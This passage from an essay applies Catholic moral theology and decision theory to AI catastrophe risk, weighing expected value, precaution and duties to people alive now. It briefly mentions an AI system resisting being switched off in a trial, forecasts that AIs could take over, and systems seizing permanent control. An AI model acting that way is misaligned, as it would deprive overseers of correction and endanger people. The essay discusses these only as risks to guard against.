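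Memory matters because we learn from experience what happens in most cases. Horvat, Roszak and Taylor apply Aquinas's ideas about harm and prudence to social work, where this makes good sense because a social worker deciding whether a child is safe at home can learn from thousands of earlier families. Nobody has lived alongside a superintelligence, so a prudent person has much less experience to learn from.

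Aquinas comes closest to the mugger's problem when he discusses caution. He says that we should guard against evils that happen often, which reason can grasp. Rare, chance evils are infinite in number, so nobody can take precautions against each of them, although a prudent person can prepare so that any surprise does less harm. This is a good answer to the mugger, because if you pay him, you have no reason to refuse the next stranger with a different story, or one who promises the same reward for not paying.

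An AI catastrophe has never happened, but engineers can describe how one might and test systems for some of the warning signs, so it shouldn't be ignored as just one of countless imaginable accidents. Aquinas's advice about surprises also applies to AI. Hospitals that can run without networked computers, for example, would be safer in an AI disaster, a cyberattack or a long power cut. Aquinas also allows for cases that ordinary rules don't fit. According to the Catholic Treasury Network's summary, he says these cases call for *gnome*, a virtue connected with prudence that guides judgement in exceptional matters. Superintelligence surely counts as exceptional, but knowing that we need *gnome* doesn't tell us how to use it.

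### The precautionary principle

Popes have a more definite rule for environmental dangers. In *Laudato si'* (186), Francis quotes the Rio Declaration of 1992, which says that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures. If objective information suggests that a project may cause such damage, he wants it halted or modified unless its promoters can demonstrate that it won't cause serious harm. Regulators, by contrast, often have to prove that a product is dangerous before they can stop it. Francis puts the burden of proof on the promoters because the people most at risk usually can't gather the evidence themselves.

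The Compendium's chapter *On Safeguarding the Environment* (469) describes a milder version of precaution, a set of guidelines for uncertain situations under which authorities make temporary decisions and revise them as facts emerge. They should keep those decisions in proportion to the precautions already taken against other risks, and compare the risks and benefits of every alternative, including doing nothing. The chapter warns that science can't quickly establish that a risk is absent, which makes Francis's demand for conclusive proof difficult to meet.

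Leo XIV makes a similar case about AI in paragraph 106 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, which appears in The Tablet's *‘The human person risks being reduced to a cog in a machine’*. He writes that calling for prudence, rigorous evaluation and sometimes a slower pace is "responsible care for the human family", not opposition to progress. He worries that technology is growing faster than the laws and institutions that could govern it, and he asks for independent oversight. He doesn't say how much to slow down or how large a risk would justify it.

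None of this requires multiplying a probability by a number of lives. The mugger fails to persuade because he has no objective information to offer.

### What if you aren't sure what is right?

The head of an AI company might know exactly how risky her system is and still not know whether it is wrong to impose that risk on others. Catholic theologians from the sixteenth to the eighteenth century argued about how to act under this kind of moral doubt. For example, a traveller might not be sure whether the church's law of fasting applies to her.

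- A strict tutiorist (from the Latin for "safer") says she must fast unless it is certain that the law doesn't apply.
- A probabiliorist says she may eat if the case for her freedom is stronger than the case for the law.
- A probabilist says she may eat if there is a solid case for her freedom, even if the case for the law is stronger. The Spanish Dominican Bartolomé de Medina defended this view in 1577.

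By a "probable" opinion they meant one with good reasons or respected authorities behind it. They weren't assigning percentages.

Pascal attacked probabilism in his *Provincial Letters* (1656–57). He has a Jesuit explain that a single serious theologian can make an opinion probable, so anyone who wants permission to do something only has to find a theologian who allows it. Rome put the letters on its list of forbidden books in 1657, but it also acted against lax moralists. In 1679 Innocent XI condemned the claim that even a slight probability is enough to act on. In 1690 Alexander VIII condemned the opposite extreme, that we may not follow even the most probable opinion. Probabilists and probabiliorists could both continue to defend their views.

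Pascal's complaint applies easily to a company that consults ethicists until one approves its plans. But probabilists required the safer course when someone else's life was at stake. A hunter who sees something move in the bushes may not shoot if it might be a man, even if it is more likely to be a deer. A developer who isn't sure whether a system will kill people is much more like the hunter than like the traveller.

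William MacAskill and Toby Ord propose a different method in *Why Maximize Expected Choiceworthiness?* (2020). An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for it according to a moral theory. You multiply each theory's score for the option by your confidence in that theory, then add up the results. Suppose the head of the company has 90% confidence in a theory on which imposing the risk is permissible and releasing the system scores 10. She has 10% confidence in a theory on which imposing the risk is gravely wrong and releasing the system scores −1,000. If waiting scores zero on both theories, releasing the system has an expected score of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −91, so she should wait. A probabiliorist who regarded this purely as a doubt about the moral law would let her go ahead.

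MacAskill and Ord are right that it matters how bad a mistake would be, and the Catholic systems give this little weight outside cases like the hunter's. But their method needs a common scale for rival moral theories, and it is again vulnerable to Pascal's mugging. If you are only 1% confident that people who are never born count as a loss, Riedener's 10¹⁷ future people still count as 10¹⁵. A probabilist can ignore an opinion with so little support.

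### Release the system or test it first?

Suppose a company has built an AI system that would prevent 10 million deaths a year through better medicine. It can release the system now or spend four years on tests that would find and remove any danger. For each choice, the table shows how many more people would die than if the company released a safe system today.

| Choice | If the system is safe | If the system is dangerous |
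|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0 | 8 billion |
| Test for four years | 40 million | 40 million |

Which choice has the higher expected value depends on how likely the danger is. At a 1% risk, releasing the system now would kill 80 million people in expectation, so the company should test. At 0.3%, the expected deaths fall to 24 million, so it should release. The two choices have equal expected value at 0.5%. If we also count the 10¹⁴ future people in Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate, the company should test unless the risk is below about one in 2.5 million.

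Someone who wants to avoid the worst case would test the system, however unlikely the danger, because 8 billion deaths are worse than 40 million. This rule is at least as extreme as maximizing expected value. Someone following it would pay Yudkowsky's mugger, since the worst result of refusing him is far worse than losing five dollars. They would refuse Bostrom's mugger, though, because he offers only a reward.

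If objective information points to a serious danger, such as a trial in which a system resisted being switched off, Francis's version of precaution requires the company to test. It doesn't matter whether the risk is 0.4% or 0.6%. The Compendium's version would also consider the 40 million deaths and would require the authorities to reconsider as results came in, so two years of reassuring tests might be enough.

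A prudent board would consult doctors, outside engineers and people who would bear the risk. It would probably also look for an option that isn't in the table, such as releasing a limited medical tool while it tested the full system. If that tool prevented 30 million of the 40 million deaths, only 10 million would remain, and even someone maximizing expected value would test at any risk above 0.125%. People who use expected-value reasoning can add a third option to the table, but they may forget to look for one if they start by calculating.

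### Can precaution forbid everything?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, because each one carries risks. Waiting four years for a medical system leads to 40 million deaths, which are serious and irreversible. If the company must prove that releasing the system is harmless, then in fairness the regulator should have to prove that delaying it is harmless, and neither can. Delay could also let a more careless rival release its own system first.

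Francis places the burden of proof on the "proposed activity", which in effect treats doing nothing as the safe choice. That makes sense when a mine threatens a village's only river, but less when sick people are waiting for treatment. The Compendium avoids this problem by including inaction among the alternatives. But the authorities then have to weigh one set of risks against another, and the principle provides no method for doing so.

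The best argument left for precaution is that a company that tests first can still release its system in four years, whereas nobody can reverse extinction. This isn't decisive, because the patients who die in the meantime can't be brought back either. Sunstein himself accepts a narrower principle, that it can be reasonable to guard against the worst case when nobody can estimate the probability of a possible catastrophe. This principle fits AI better than most dangers.

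### Does prudence need expected value?

Prudence doesn't forbid everything, but it gives no procedure that other people can check. Two honest company boards could consider the same evidence and reach opposite decisions, and a dishonest board could call any decision prudent. Aquinas adds a further difficulty because he holds that only good people have true prudence, and that a robber who plans his robberies well has a false kind. Outsiders would then need to judge directors' characters as well as their reasons to know whether a company had acted prudently.

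An expected-value calculation lets a critic ask where the 1% came from. This is an advantage, though a smaller one if the number was a guess. A prudent board could publish its reasons, name the people it consulted and say what would change its mind. The Compendium asks for such transparency, and the independent oversight that Leo wants would help to enforce it. Outsiders could then check how the board reached its decision, even if they couldn't prove that the decision was right.

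Riedener thinks Aquinas's ethics needs something like expected value. Aquinas says that an unforeseen consequence makes an act worse if it usually follows from acts of that kind, but not if it follows by accident and seldom. Riedener objects that throwing stones off a cliff is wrong even if they kill somebody below in only 5% of cases. He says Aquinas lacked the concept of expected value, and that today we would interpret double effect in terms of that concept "or some related one".

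Riedener is right about the stones, and Aquinas does need some way to let a harm's seriousness make up for its low probability. But someone can agree that a 5% chance of killing a stranger matters without agreeing that a one in 10¹⁶ chance matters as long as the stakes are high enough. The company's board could calculate the 80 million and 40 million expected deaths as part of taking counsel, and then ask whether anyone had good evidence for the 1%. If nobody did, that would be a reason to run some of the tests before deciding.

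## Is the danger to people alive now reason enough to worry about AI catastrophe?

About 8 billion people are alive today, so a 1% chance that AI kills everyone means 80 million expected deaths, not counting anyone yet to be born. A critic who thinks that people who never exist lose nothing, or that the living come first, still has to take those expected deaths seriously.

Some researchers think the risk is much higher than 1%. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that "we all die" at about 50%, which would mean 4 billion expected deaths. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the risk of extinction at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that a safety researcher at Anthropic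 gives a similar figure for the next ten years alone. People who expect a catastrophe are more likely to go into AI safety, so these three aren't a fair sample. But even if the true risk were a hundredth of Nanda's figure, the expected deaths would be 8 million.

This case is secular, and some of the people who make it are sympathetic to longtermism. In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) criticises longtermism as a way of winning support for work on existential risk. He finds the philosophy interesting but worries that it rarely adds anything in practice. He argues that if AI might kill readers and everyone they know, they don't need to care about descendants in distant millennia to worry about it.

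### Will advanced AI arrive while we are alive?

Alexander's argument works only if dangerous AI arrives soon enough to kill people alive today. He cited the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who had estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives later dates. The institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as an affordable system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects AGI by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records at prediction, said 2047. Multiplying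 the experts' 80% and 75% gives very roughly a 60% chance of AGI by 2065, when a typical person alive today would be about 70.

Those dates may well be too late. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, while experts had done better but still underestimated it. For example, the institute's own survey asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and the median answers were between three and four hours. A model reached three hours and six minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

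Forecasters who specialise in AI expect faster progress. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a colleague gave a 60% chance of this by January 2030 and 80% by 2035, assuming only technical difficulty slows it down.

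In November the evaluator METR reported on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. In *Crunch time is now more than ever*, Häggström (2026) quotes Cotra's reaction that the report "naively" points to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months, though Mowshowitz also mentions many sceptics.

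Even the slowest of these forecasts has advanced AI arriving within the lifetimes of most people alive today. An arrival date doesn't measure risk, though, since a system could outperform every accountant without harming anyone.

### What should a government pay?

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of the Oxford volume on longtermism, Shulman and Thornley object to using the usual longtermist argument to guide government policy. Many citizens reject its premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. The argument also "overshoots", because it would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. A government that followed it might cut pensions and medical care to build underground colonies whose residents never meet outsiders, and voters would soon remove that government from office.

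They instead propose the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use for road safety. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. For the next century they use Toby Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war, which combine to about 17%, or 1.85% per decade. Because the world has fewer than 9 billion people, each person's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5/9 of the chance that one happens. An American's risk over the next decade is therefore about 1%, ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

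Shulman and Thornley then list measures the United States could take, including better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would cut each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points and save an expected 181,500 lives in a population of 330 million. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive.

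They consider these inputs cautious. If the package lowers the risk by 0.5 points, which they think more likely, the benefits are over five times the costs. A higher value per life and a lower discount rate raise the benefit-cost ratio to more than 20.

The weakest figure is the 0.1 percentage points. To support it, they ask readers to imagine many worlds that differ from ours only in what we are unsure about, and whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That seems plausible, but it is only a judgement. AI also gets little of the money, at most $10 billion, because most of the package is for pandemics. On their figures, spending $10 billion on AI safety would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about one in 65,000.

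The package can pass this test without being the best way to save lives. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save 5 million people worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each, 20 times the cost of saving a life with bednets. A government that valued foreigners as much as its own citizens would fund bednets first. AI safety might do better than the rest of the package. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, and with 8 billion people alive, it saves more people alive today per dollar than bednets do if the risk of catastrophe from AI is above about 0.3%.

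Arguing from the danger to people alive now avoids longtermism but still relies on expected value and aggregation. The figure of 80 million expected deaths is the sum of 8 billion people's separate chances of dying, so Taurek's and Grisez's objections to such totals still apply, as do dignity-based objections to putting a price on lives.

### Cases that don't add people up

If a company exposes you to a 1% chance of dying, you have a complaint, and it is no weaker if you are the only one in danger. The philosopher David McCarthy argues in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997) that people have a right that others not impose risks of harm on them. John Oberdiek adds in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that imposing a risk on someone can wrong them even if the harm never occurs, because it takes away safe options.

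But if every risk required consent, any one person could forbid all driving. Hansson avoids this problem by asking whether a risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking. Cars can pass that test, but a dangerous AI system may not.

Contractualists reach a similar position for different reasons. T.M. Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Only individuals can object to a principle, each on their own behalf, so a million small complaints don't combine into a large one.

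Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applied this view to extinction in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017). She considered four reasons why causing extinction might be wrong: it would prevent future people from existing, end civilisation and the only known form of intelligent life, bring living people pain or early death, and cause them psychological suffering. She concluded that only the last two can make it wrong, because people who never exist can't object to anything and nobody has a complaint about the loss of civilisation unless it makes somebody's life worse. So extinction might wrong no one if everyone freely stopped having children, but an AI that killed everybody would wrong all its victims.

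Her later book *What We Owe to Future People* (2024) develops a contractualist account of duties between generations. Johann Frick instead argues in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) that humanity is valuable for its own sake, which gives us a reason to preserve it that doesn't depend on how many happy people will live in the future. Riedener's Thomist reasons for preventing extinction don't depend on that number either.

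Samuel Scheffler, in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), starts from what living people care about. Suppose you knew that you would live to old age but that an asteroid would destroy the earth thirty days after your death. Scheffler thinks most of us would be horrified and would lose interest in much of what we now do. A cancer researcher might see little point in work that would take decades to produce results. He concludes that part of the value of our lives depends on other people, even strangers, living after us.

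Scheffler's argument gives a ninety-year-old woman, whom AI is unlikely to kill, a reason to care about extinction. The philosopher Susan Wolf, in a reply printed with Scheffler's lectures, doubted that we would or should despair so completely, since people could still comfort and care for one another. It is also unclear how far into the future Scheffler's argument reaches. The cancer researcher wants there to be patients in fifty years but may not care whether there are any in 50,000 years.

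Much of this work predates the debate over longtermism, so using it as an alternative to longtermism is partly an inference. It explains why reckless developers would wrong people alive now, but like the appeal to dignity, it doesn't settle how a government should divide its budget between AI safety and malaria.

### People who will die without it

The most serious objection to basing the case on people alive now is that they may also die for lack of advanced AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day, and thinks superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing. At that rate about 62 million people die each year, so one percentage point of extinction risk equals, in expected deaths, only about fifteen months of ordinary deaths. He compares humanity to a heart patient who is considering a dangerous operation and will die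 soon without it.

His first model is a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that without it, people have 40 years left on average. If it works, everyone has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old forever, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so when *x* is below about 97%. Even if a successful launch adds only 20 years to people's lives, they should accept a risk of up to 33%.

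"Now or never" is an unrealistic choice, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while researchers make the system safer. The table gives some of the optimal delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The rows show the share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year, and the columns show the initial risk.

| Risk removed each year | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
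| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

In this model, 2.5% of people die each year. In the 20% column, a launch would have had an 80% chance of saving them. Waiting a year therefore reduces the chance of survival by about two percentage points, and is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by more than that.

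Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the actual system to study. In many of his scenarios the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it. When he adds tests that reveal how dangerous the system is, the average risk at launch in his eight scenarios still ranges from about 4% to 21%, partly because he starts by treating risks from 1% to 99% as equally likely.

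The results depend heavily on the assumptions. If people discount later years of life by 3% a year, the delay for a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year goes from zero to 29 years. The assumption that one in 40 people dies every year is a bigger problem. With 8 billion people, that means 200 million deaths a year. The real number is less than a third of that, because most people now alive are young and in little danger of dying soon. Using the real rate in the same calculation lengthens the delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year from eight months to roughly ten years. Bostrom's basic point still holds after this correction, but his case for hurrying is much weaker.

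In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader objected that living people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. A defender of the paper agreed that concern for children favours waiting, but said that concern for ageing parents favours hurrying.

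The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A heart patient chooses the operation, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would impose the risk on 8 billion people, most of whom are not close to death. Bostrom recognises that their interests conflict. He says that the old, the sick and the poor should prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst-off makes the best date earlier still. This is a problem for critics who appeal to the preferential option for the poor. But it assumes that the poor would get the treatments, even though children still die today because they don't have a bednet.

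Giving up aggregation doesn't automatically favour caution either. If a woman's cancer will kill her within a year unless the system is released, and contractualists compare her with one healthy man who faces a 1% risk from its release, she has far more at stake. The billions of others who share his position don't change that comparison. Contractualists can reply that the company would endanger him by releasing the system, but would only fail to rescue her by withholding it. That is a good reply if our duties not to kill are stronger than our duties to save, as most religious authorities on hard cases believe.

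### What changes without far-future people

Leaving out far-future people limits how much it is worth spending. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, Americans should pay up to $646 billion to lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Counting the 10¹⁴ future people in Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate, at $7 million each, would make the same reduction worth $700 quadrillion, thousands of times the world's annual output. Shulman and Thornley still think ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist policy. Their main exception is refuges to help civilisation recover, which do little for people alive today. They want longtermists to persuade citizens to pay for these voluntarily.

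Counting only people alive now has an even larger effect on how long it makes sense to wait. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that a utilitarian who counts all possible future people should accept a delay of over 10 million years to lower existential risk by one percentage point. When he counts only existing people, most of the delays he calculates are shorter than a human lifetime, and many are zero. Some critics of longtermism would therefore have less reason, on their own premises, to slow AI down.

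If only people alive now count, extinction also loses most of its special importance compared with lesser disasters. Suppose a government can lower the chance of an AI-designed plague that would kill 99% of people by one percentage point, or lower the chance of extinction by 0.9 points. The first option saves 79 million living people in expectation and the second saves 72 million, so on this view the government should choose the first. A longtermist would choose the second, because the plague would leave 80 million survivors who could rebuild.

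Alexander gives a similar example, in which you can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or eliminate a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would kill 10 billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, someone who counts only people alive now should be indifferent, while a longtermist would choose to eliminate the risk of war. He thinks such choices rarely arise in practice, and AI safety work often reduces both kinds of disaster.

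The harm of a permanent tyranny is harder to account for if we count only people alive today. Nearly all of them will be dead in a hundred years unless AI greatly extends their lives, so a tyranny that lasts a century is about as bad for them as one that lasts a million years. Anyone who thinks the longer one is much worse needs a reason to care about later generations, though the duty of solidarity would be enough.

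## Does Christian ethics have its own reasons to prevent human extinction?

Most people think extinction would be much worse than a plague that killed 99% of people. Stefan Riedener argues that followers of Aquinas can explain why without adding up the welfare of future people. He is replying to effective altruists, and he agrees with them that preventing extinction is extremely important.

Riedener considers only cases in which humanity dies out through its own actions and no other intelligence replaces it. This includes a man-made pandemic but excludes an asteroid impact and an AI system that kills everyone and keeps operating. He also asks what humanity as a whole ought to do, rather than what each person ought to do.

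### Three reasons from Aquinas

Aquinas finds God's plan for people in their natural inclinations, which include having and raising children. He approves of celibacy, so no individual has to do this, but he thinks humanity as a whole has a duty to continue the species. If we wiped ourselves out, we would fail in that duty and could never fulfil any other part of our nature either. Riedener calls this a total moral failure of the species. Natural law allows a dying man to refuse treatment that would only prolong his life, so it might seem to allow a species to end too. Riedener answers that a species doesn't age as a person does, so humanity has no natural time to stop.

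"Total" is an exaggeration, because a woman who lived well in 1300 fulfilled her nature, and nothing that happens in 2100 can undo that. Extinction would still be a real failure to continue the species.

Riedener's next reason is pride, which Aquinas considers the gravest sin. A proud person aims above the place God has given him. In most of the scenarios Riedener has in mind, people die because of a technology they wrongly thought they could control. They would also have made a decision about life and death on an enormous scale, and Aquinas reserves such decisions for God. But whether people are guilty of pride depends on how they act, not on the outcome. A company that released an untested superintelligence would be guilty of it even if nothing went wrong, and a disaster might still happen at a company that took every sensible precaution. Pride is therefore more useful for condemning recklessness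 now than for judging how bad extinction would be.

The last reason is the value of humanity. Aquinas thinks people differ in kind from every other bodily creature because they can know God, which makes them his image. On his view, human extinction would remove the most valuable thing in the physical universe. For a standard utilitarian, by contrast, a world of flourishing societies differs only in degree from a world containing one lizard that enjoys the sun. Riedener thinks atheists can accept reasons similar to Aquinas's, since Kant also held that human beings alone among earthly creatures are ends in themselves.

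A single village could keep God's image in the world and continue the species, so neither reason gets stronger when the possible population rises from 10 billion to 10¹⁷. A Thomist can therefore reject the longtermists' arithmetic and still give extinction special importance. If a government could prevent extinction or such a plague, but not both, Riedener's reasons would favour preventing extinction, because survivors of the plague could still have children and know God. But those reasons don't determine how many extra deaths the government should accept to do so. If the loss of God's image outranks every lesser loss, even the tiniest reduction in extinction risk would take priority over everything else, which is as hard to accept as it was for rules that give life absolute priority.

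### A duty that charity cannot offset

Aquinas says that someone who kills by accident, without having taken "due care", is in a sense guilty of homicide. Good intentions alone don't satisfy the doctrine of double effect. Riedener compares humanity's present conduct to speeding over a pedestrian crossing to reach a faculty meeting on time. He thinks it is wrong to go on without measures such as AI safety research, because they would sacrifice little of what new technologies promise.

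If he is right, preventing extinction is part of the duty not to harm, not a form of charity. The order of charity, which ranks the people we should help, then gives no reason to discount it, and good works elsewhere can't make up for neglecting it. A professor who gives half her salary to a malaria charity still must not speed over the crossing, and an AI company that pays for bednets still must not skip its safety tests.

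Riedener goes further and argues that Christians have strong reasons to give money to reduce the risk of extinction, even if this leaves considerably less for traditional charity. That doesn't follow for most donors. The professor has to slow down, but a man watching from a café doesn't harm anyone by staying in his seat. If the man pays for a speed camera, he is being generous, and he can reasonably ask whether bednets would be a better use of the money. A nurse in Bolivia who has nothing to do with AI is in the same position as that man.

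Riedener could reply that the duty belongs to humanity, so everyone has a share in it. Some people clearly do, including investors in AI companies and officials who decide what those companies may release. But the investors' first obligation is to stop contributing to the danger, and the officials' is to regulate it. A donation would not replace either. Aquinas's treatment of celibacy also counts against a duty on every individual. On his account, a monk need not have children even though humanity must. Perhaps a nurse likewise need not work on AI safety, even if humanity must.

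The cause of the danger matters too. Riedener thinks that letting an asteroid destroy humanity would be a serious moral failure, though perhaps not as grave as destroying ourselves. Since nobody caused the asteroid, paying to deflect it is a way of helping people, and it has to compete for money with other aid, such as bednets. A longtermist would treat the asteroid and a reckless AI company alike if they were equally likely to end humanity.

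The duty of due care also does not settle how much to spend. It requires a driver to slow down near a school, but not to drive at walking pace. Suppose an AI company could spend $1 billion on tests that lowered the risk of catastrophe from 1% to 0.1%, and another $1 billion to lower it by a further one in ten million. The duty clearly requires the first set of tests. The second would save 800 people alive today in expectation. To decide whether the duty requires it too, the company would have to weigh the harm against the cost, which Riedener thinks requires something like expected value. The company could also meet its duty by not building the system, which would take no money from anyone's aid budget.

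### If machines replace us

Many people who fear that AI will kill us expect the AI itself to survive. Riedener leaves open whether humanity would then have fallen short of its natural purpose or fulfilled it through its ingenuity, and whether a more perfect form of reason would make the universe more valuable.

The inclination Aquinas describes is to raise human children, so an AI that outlived us would not continue the species. The charge of pride would still apply to developers who had created something they could not control. Whether the universe would lose its most valuable part depends on what the machines are. Leo XIV says AI systems have no experiences, and the Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on AI that Francis approved, calls AI "a pale reflection of humanity". On that view, a universe full of machines would contain no bodily creature that could know God. A Christian who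 thinks some future AI might have a mind can't be so confident that the most valuable part would be lost.

One can condemn a company whose carelessness kills everyone without settling that question, because killing people is wrong even if something better takes their place. Riedener notes that killing the last human beings would be wrong simply as killing, but he sets this aside because he wants to know what is special about extinction. For AI, the duty not to kill covers more cases than his three reasons do, although it doesn't cover a system that took permanent control and left everyone alive.

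### Would God allow humanity to die out?

Some Christians may think extinction is impossible because God would not let his own image perish. Riedener replies that faith may comfort Christians whatever happens, but it doesn't excuse them from taking care. God also rules over the roads, for example, and Christians should still stop at red lights and check their brakes as carefully as everyone else.

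This is a good answer to someone who trusts God in general, but a weaker one to someone who relies on a particular promise. God has not promised any driver a safe journey, but after the flood he does promise that water will never again destroy all life. Riedener points out that the Bible also contains many grimmer passages, such as the one in Revelation where the nations gather for battle just before earth and heaven disappear.

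The former Catholic who disagreed with Wygnański in the discussion of *A Theologian's Response to Anthropogenic Existential Risk* had better evidence. This reader cited the creeds, which say that Christ will judge the living and the dead, and Paul's words about those "who are alive, who are left" on that day. The reader added that scripture warns of individuals being lost but never suggests that the whole species might be.

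Wygnański answers that God may not have fixed the date of the end. Many early Christian writers thought prayer and repentance could delay or hasten it, and Tertullian prayed for delay. Wygnański compares humanity to a young believer who has a vocation and is free to squander it. He acknowledges that Aquinas thought a universe without human beings was impossible, so Riedener is applying Aquinas's principles to a case Aquinas ruled out. But even if the date can change, somebody may still have to be alive when the end comes.

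The reader seems to have the stronger case from scripture, but the promise would protect very few people. In Genesis, the flood kills everyone except the eight people on Noah's ark. If God guarantees only that some people will be left when Christ returns, an AI catastrophe could kill 99.99% of the eight billion people alive today and still leave 800,000. So even Christians who are certain that humanity will survive have no reason to be calm about AI.

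### Should Christians give up some control?

Dominic Roser, who edited the collection *Effective Altruism and Religion* with Riedener and Markus Huppenbauer, thinks Christians should take more from effective altruism. But he sees a tension between effective altruists' wish to control outcomes and the Christian practice of leaving them to God. In the book of Judges, God has Gideon go to war with 300 men when 32,000 are available. Jesus tells his followers not to worry about tomorrow and points to the lilies, which do no work.

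Roser suggests several reasons for such passages. God understands a complicated world better than we do, and relying on him teaches people humility. Some matters, possibly including how long humanity lasts, may be God's business alone. The Bible also recommends planning, and Roser doesn't conclude that Christians should stop. He observes that people who reject effective altruists' methods usually give to whatever cause they come across first rather than trusting God.

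In a note to his own chapter, Riedener objects that this halfway position is unstable. He can see why God's existence might require full caution, or make caution unnecessary, but not why it would allow Christians to check their brakes somewhat less often. He dismisses the position too quickly, because people who share a task often do their own part and trust a partner with the rest. But it is hard to know which part is ours. Gideon sent men home because God told him to, and no AI company can claim that God told it to do less safety testing.

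If humanity's lifespan does belong to God, a company that gambles with it by building an AI system is taking control that doesn't belong to it. Roser's advice to give up control would then mean not building the system. That advice is more of a problem for longtermists who hope to steer the next million years than for those who want companies to be careful.

### Do Christian beliefs weaken the case for AI safety?

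Ozy Brennan, an atheist who is sympathetic to effective altruism, thinks they do. In *Christians and effective altruism*, Brennan reviews *All the Lives You Can Change*, a book that introduces Christians to the movement, and complains that it recommends the same work on the far future as secular authors do. Most people in AI safety believe that it is extremely hard to give an AI safe goals, that failure might kill everybody, and that this would destroy all value in the universe. Brennan thinks Christians have reason to doubt each of these beliefs:

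- Christians believe that morality is a fact about the universe. The right goals for an AI would then differ in kind from the wrong ones, so they should be easier to specify.
- Christians believe they already know how humanity will end, and it isn't through an AI that releases a pandemic.
- Christians expect a world of infinite goodness to follow, so the end of humanity would not be the end of everything valuable.

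The point about morality is the least convincing. Christians think that people live under the same moral truth and ignore it every day, so a machine could presumably ignore it too. One reader told Brennan that a superintelligent AI might be a kind of Antichrist. The hope of a better world to come weakens Riedener's argument from the value of humanity but not the duty not to kill, since Christians forbid murder even when they expect the victim to go to heaven.

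Brennan's sharpest question is what work to prevent extinction achieves if God will never permit extinction, since humanity would survive with or without that work. The book answers that God may prevent extinction *through* the people who work on it. Brennan replies that God might equally have chosen someone to be a surgeon in a rich country, where one more surgeon makes little difference. If Christians accept that reasoning, they can no longer choose between causes by comparing results, which is the method of effective altruism. This is a problem for a donor who wants to prevent extinction in particular, but it matters little for an AI developer, who could kill billions of people without ending the species.

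Brennan concludes that Christian longtermists should worry less about extinction and more about "values lock-in", in which one set of values becomes permanent, and "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose control to AI. They might also try to preserve the church, since it is one of the oldest human institutions. Catholic documents on AI support the worry about control more than the worry about extinction.

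### What the church has said about catastrophic AI

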